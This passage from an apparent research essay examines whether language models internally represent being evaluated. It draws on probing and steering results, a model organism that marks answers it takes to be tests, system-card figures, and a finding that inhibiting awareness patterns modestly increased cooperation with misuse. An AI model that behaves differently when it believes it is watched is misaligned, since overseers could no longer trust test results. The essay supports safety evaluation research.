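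They compared their directions with random ones for classification and for the link with statements, but they report no such comparison for steering. The emoticon feature that restored about a fifth of Llama's lost accuracy shows why one is needed. They also pushed the opposite way along the same directions, towards "ordinary use", and this changed the judge's score less. That makes general disruption a less likely explanation, since an equally large push the opposite way should also have disrupted the model.

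This still doesn't show that the direction stands for being tested. It comes partly from prompts that mention an AI evaluator, so adding it might just make the model more likely to write about evaluators. Probing and steering often favor different directions for other properties too. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected the property differed from the one that best steered it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

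### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Researchers usually cannot check a probe's reading of a particular prompt, because they don't know whether the model recognised that prompt as a test. What the model says is not a reliable guide. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested was lower for Opus 4.6, at 2.3% compared with 11.0%. Counting only these remarks would make the newer model seem less aware of being tested. Asking afterwards is also unreliable, because a model may recognise a test only once someone asks about it.

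Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report these figures and try to supply the missing label. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it takes itself to be under evaluation, and to mention evaluation less in its reasoning. A model trained for study in this way is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

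The section sign appeared mostly in answers to exam-style questions. When a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) identified the model as one trained to use the sign, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a standard exam benchmark. It appeared in only 14.8% of answers to real users' messages and 5.0% of answers to one set of harmful requests, although those requests also came from a benchmark. By this measure, what the organism recognizes as a test looks quite similar to what Devbunova's format probe detects.

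However, when the system prompt also stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the figure for the harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. Two very different cues, exam format and an explicit statement, could therefore produce the same response. As the moving piece of iron showed, having many causes doesn't make an effect a representation, but the response was not tied to exam format alone. It was not fully general either, because in two sets of tasks that required the model to use tools or pursue a longer assignment, it appeared in at most 6.3% of answers even with the explicit statement.

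Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict from the activations which answers would contain the sign. They used ten linear probes, 22 readings from a method that translates activations into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None worked reliably. The researchers built every method on the model as it was before its special training, so that the methods could not learn what the sign meant. This was a fair way to imitate the search for an unknown state, but the special training might have changed where the model stores the relevant information.

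The failure is therefore stronger evidence of the methods' limits than of anything about the organism. The organism's answers depend on the prompt through its activations, so the large differences between kinds of prompts must leave some trace there. A successful probe trained directly on the sign would confirm that trace, but it might only detect preparation to write the sign. Funahashi's monkey experiments had the same problem, since activity during the delay could have reflected either the remembered cue or the coming eye movement.

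### Measurements in developers' system cards

AI companies publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's now include white-box results, which draw on a model's activations as well as its text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for individual turns in its main behavioural tests:

| Awareness of a possible test | Share of turns |
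|---|---|
| None detected | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The activations clearly indicated awareness in 6.8% of turns, and the model mentioned a test in only about one in 23 of those. It mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns overall, and the activations clearly indicated awareness in only about a quarter of those. The two measures therefore coincided in about 0.3% of turns. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in about 0.07% (6.8% × 1.1%), so the higher figure suggests some connection. The figures are rounded and leave out the unclear turns, but they suggest that each measure misses cases the other detects.

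*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter standard used in a later card. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means the readings connect the model's awareness to a particular choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

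This standard comes closer to Ramsey's question because it concerns what the state does. But the judge is still interpreting a record of what happened, and nobody has changed the state to see whether the choice would change. In cheema's view, the card also gives little or no indication of how, or how much, awareness alters the model's behaviour. A rise from 32% to 43% could mean that awareness influences more choices, that it has become easier to detect, or both.

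Anthropic inhibited activation patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated several kinds of tests, including those of deception and biology knowledge. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the finding that some harmful behaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while other results changed little.

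Anthropic offers two explanations. The model might behave worse in realistic conditions than its tests suggest. Or it might recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with a real criminal. If the second explanation is right, the patterns might stand for something like "this request is suspicious", and tests would activate them because so many tests contain suspicious requests.

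A researcher could distinguish a state for being tested from a state for suspicion by comparing harmless tests with realistic attempts at misuse. The first should be active for a harmless spelling test, and the second for a convincing attempt at fraud. Recognising tests might also affect behaviour less than either explanation assumes. Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. For example, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that stated awareness had limited effects in open-weight models, while Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less common.

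### Separating cues from a common state

A better experiment would use pairs of prompts with the same format, so that format couldn't reveal whether the model is being evaluated. For example, both prompts in a pair could contain a multiple-choice question and a short note. In one version, the user has to answer the question for a teacher and wants the model's help. In the other, the user is grading the model. Both notes can mention a teacher, a grade and an answer, so that the vocabulary reveals little about who is being graded. The researcher would make similar pairs from coding tasks, invented emails and casual requests.

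She would then build a probe from three of these kinds of prompts and test it on the fourth, using collections left out of the training. She should choose the layer beforehand and use several framings. Noël estimates that, on favourable assumptions, comparing models reliably takes about nine framings. A probe that passed would be detecting something more general than one cue, but the model might still not use the property it detects.

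To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, the researcher could train it to end its answer with a particular symbol when an exam question is a test of the model, and to omit the symbol when the user only wants homework help. If the model then used the symbol correctly in coding tasks and emails, it would resemble the housekeeper who hears that the slippers belong to the pope and already knows how to treat them. If it had only a separate habit for each kind of prompt, it should use the symbol correctly only on exam questions.

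The researcher could then copy the candidate state from a test into the matching ordinary prompt. This should change several responses together, including the symbol and the answer to a direct question about being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) also contains indirect questions, such as whether a conversation seems to have arisen naturally. Including these would help show that the effect doesn't depend on the word "evaluation". Random changes of the same size should not produce the same pattern.

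The main possibilities lead to different predictions:

| What the model has | Follows who is being graded | New response carries over to other kinds of test | Copying the state changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A format detector | No | No | Nothing consistently, since the formats match |
| A separate habit for each kind of test | Possibly | No | Responses to one kind of test |
| A relay for a single response | Yes | No | That response only |
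| A state standing for being tested | Yes | Yes | Several related responses |

These predictions assume that the model has a reason to use the state. A model could register that someone is grading it and still give the same answer, as an honest student would. The new symbol helps because it gives the model a harmless way to use the state even when awareness doesn't change the rest of the answer.

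The experiment should also include cases where the model is mistaken. The researcher could let the model believe that a user is grading it, then reveal that the user only wanted help with homework. If one state guides the model's responses, they should all be wrong in the same way, and that one correction should change them all, much as the woman with the missing sideboard could correct both her answers at once.
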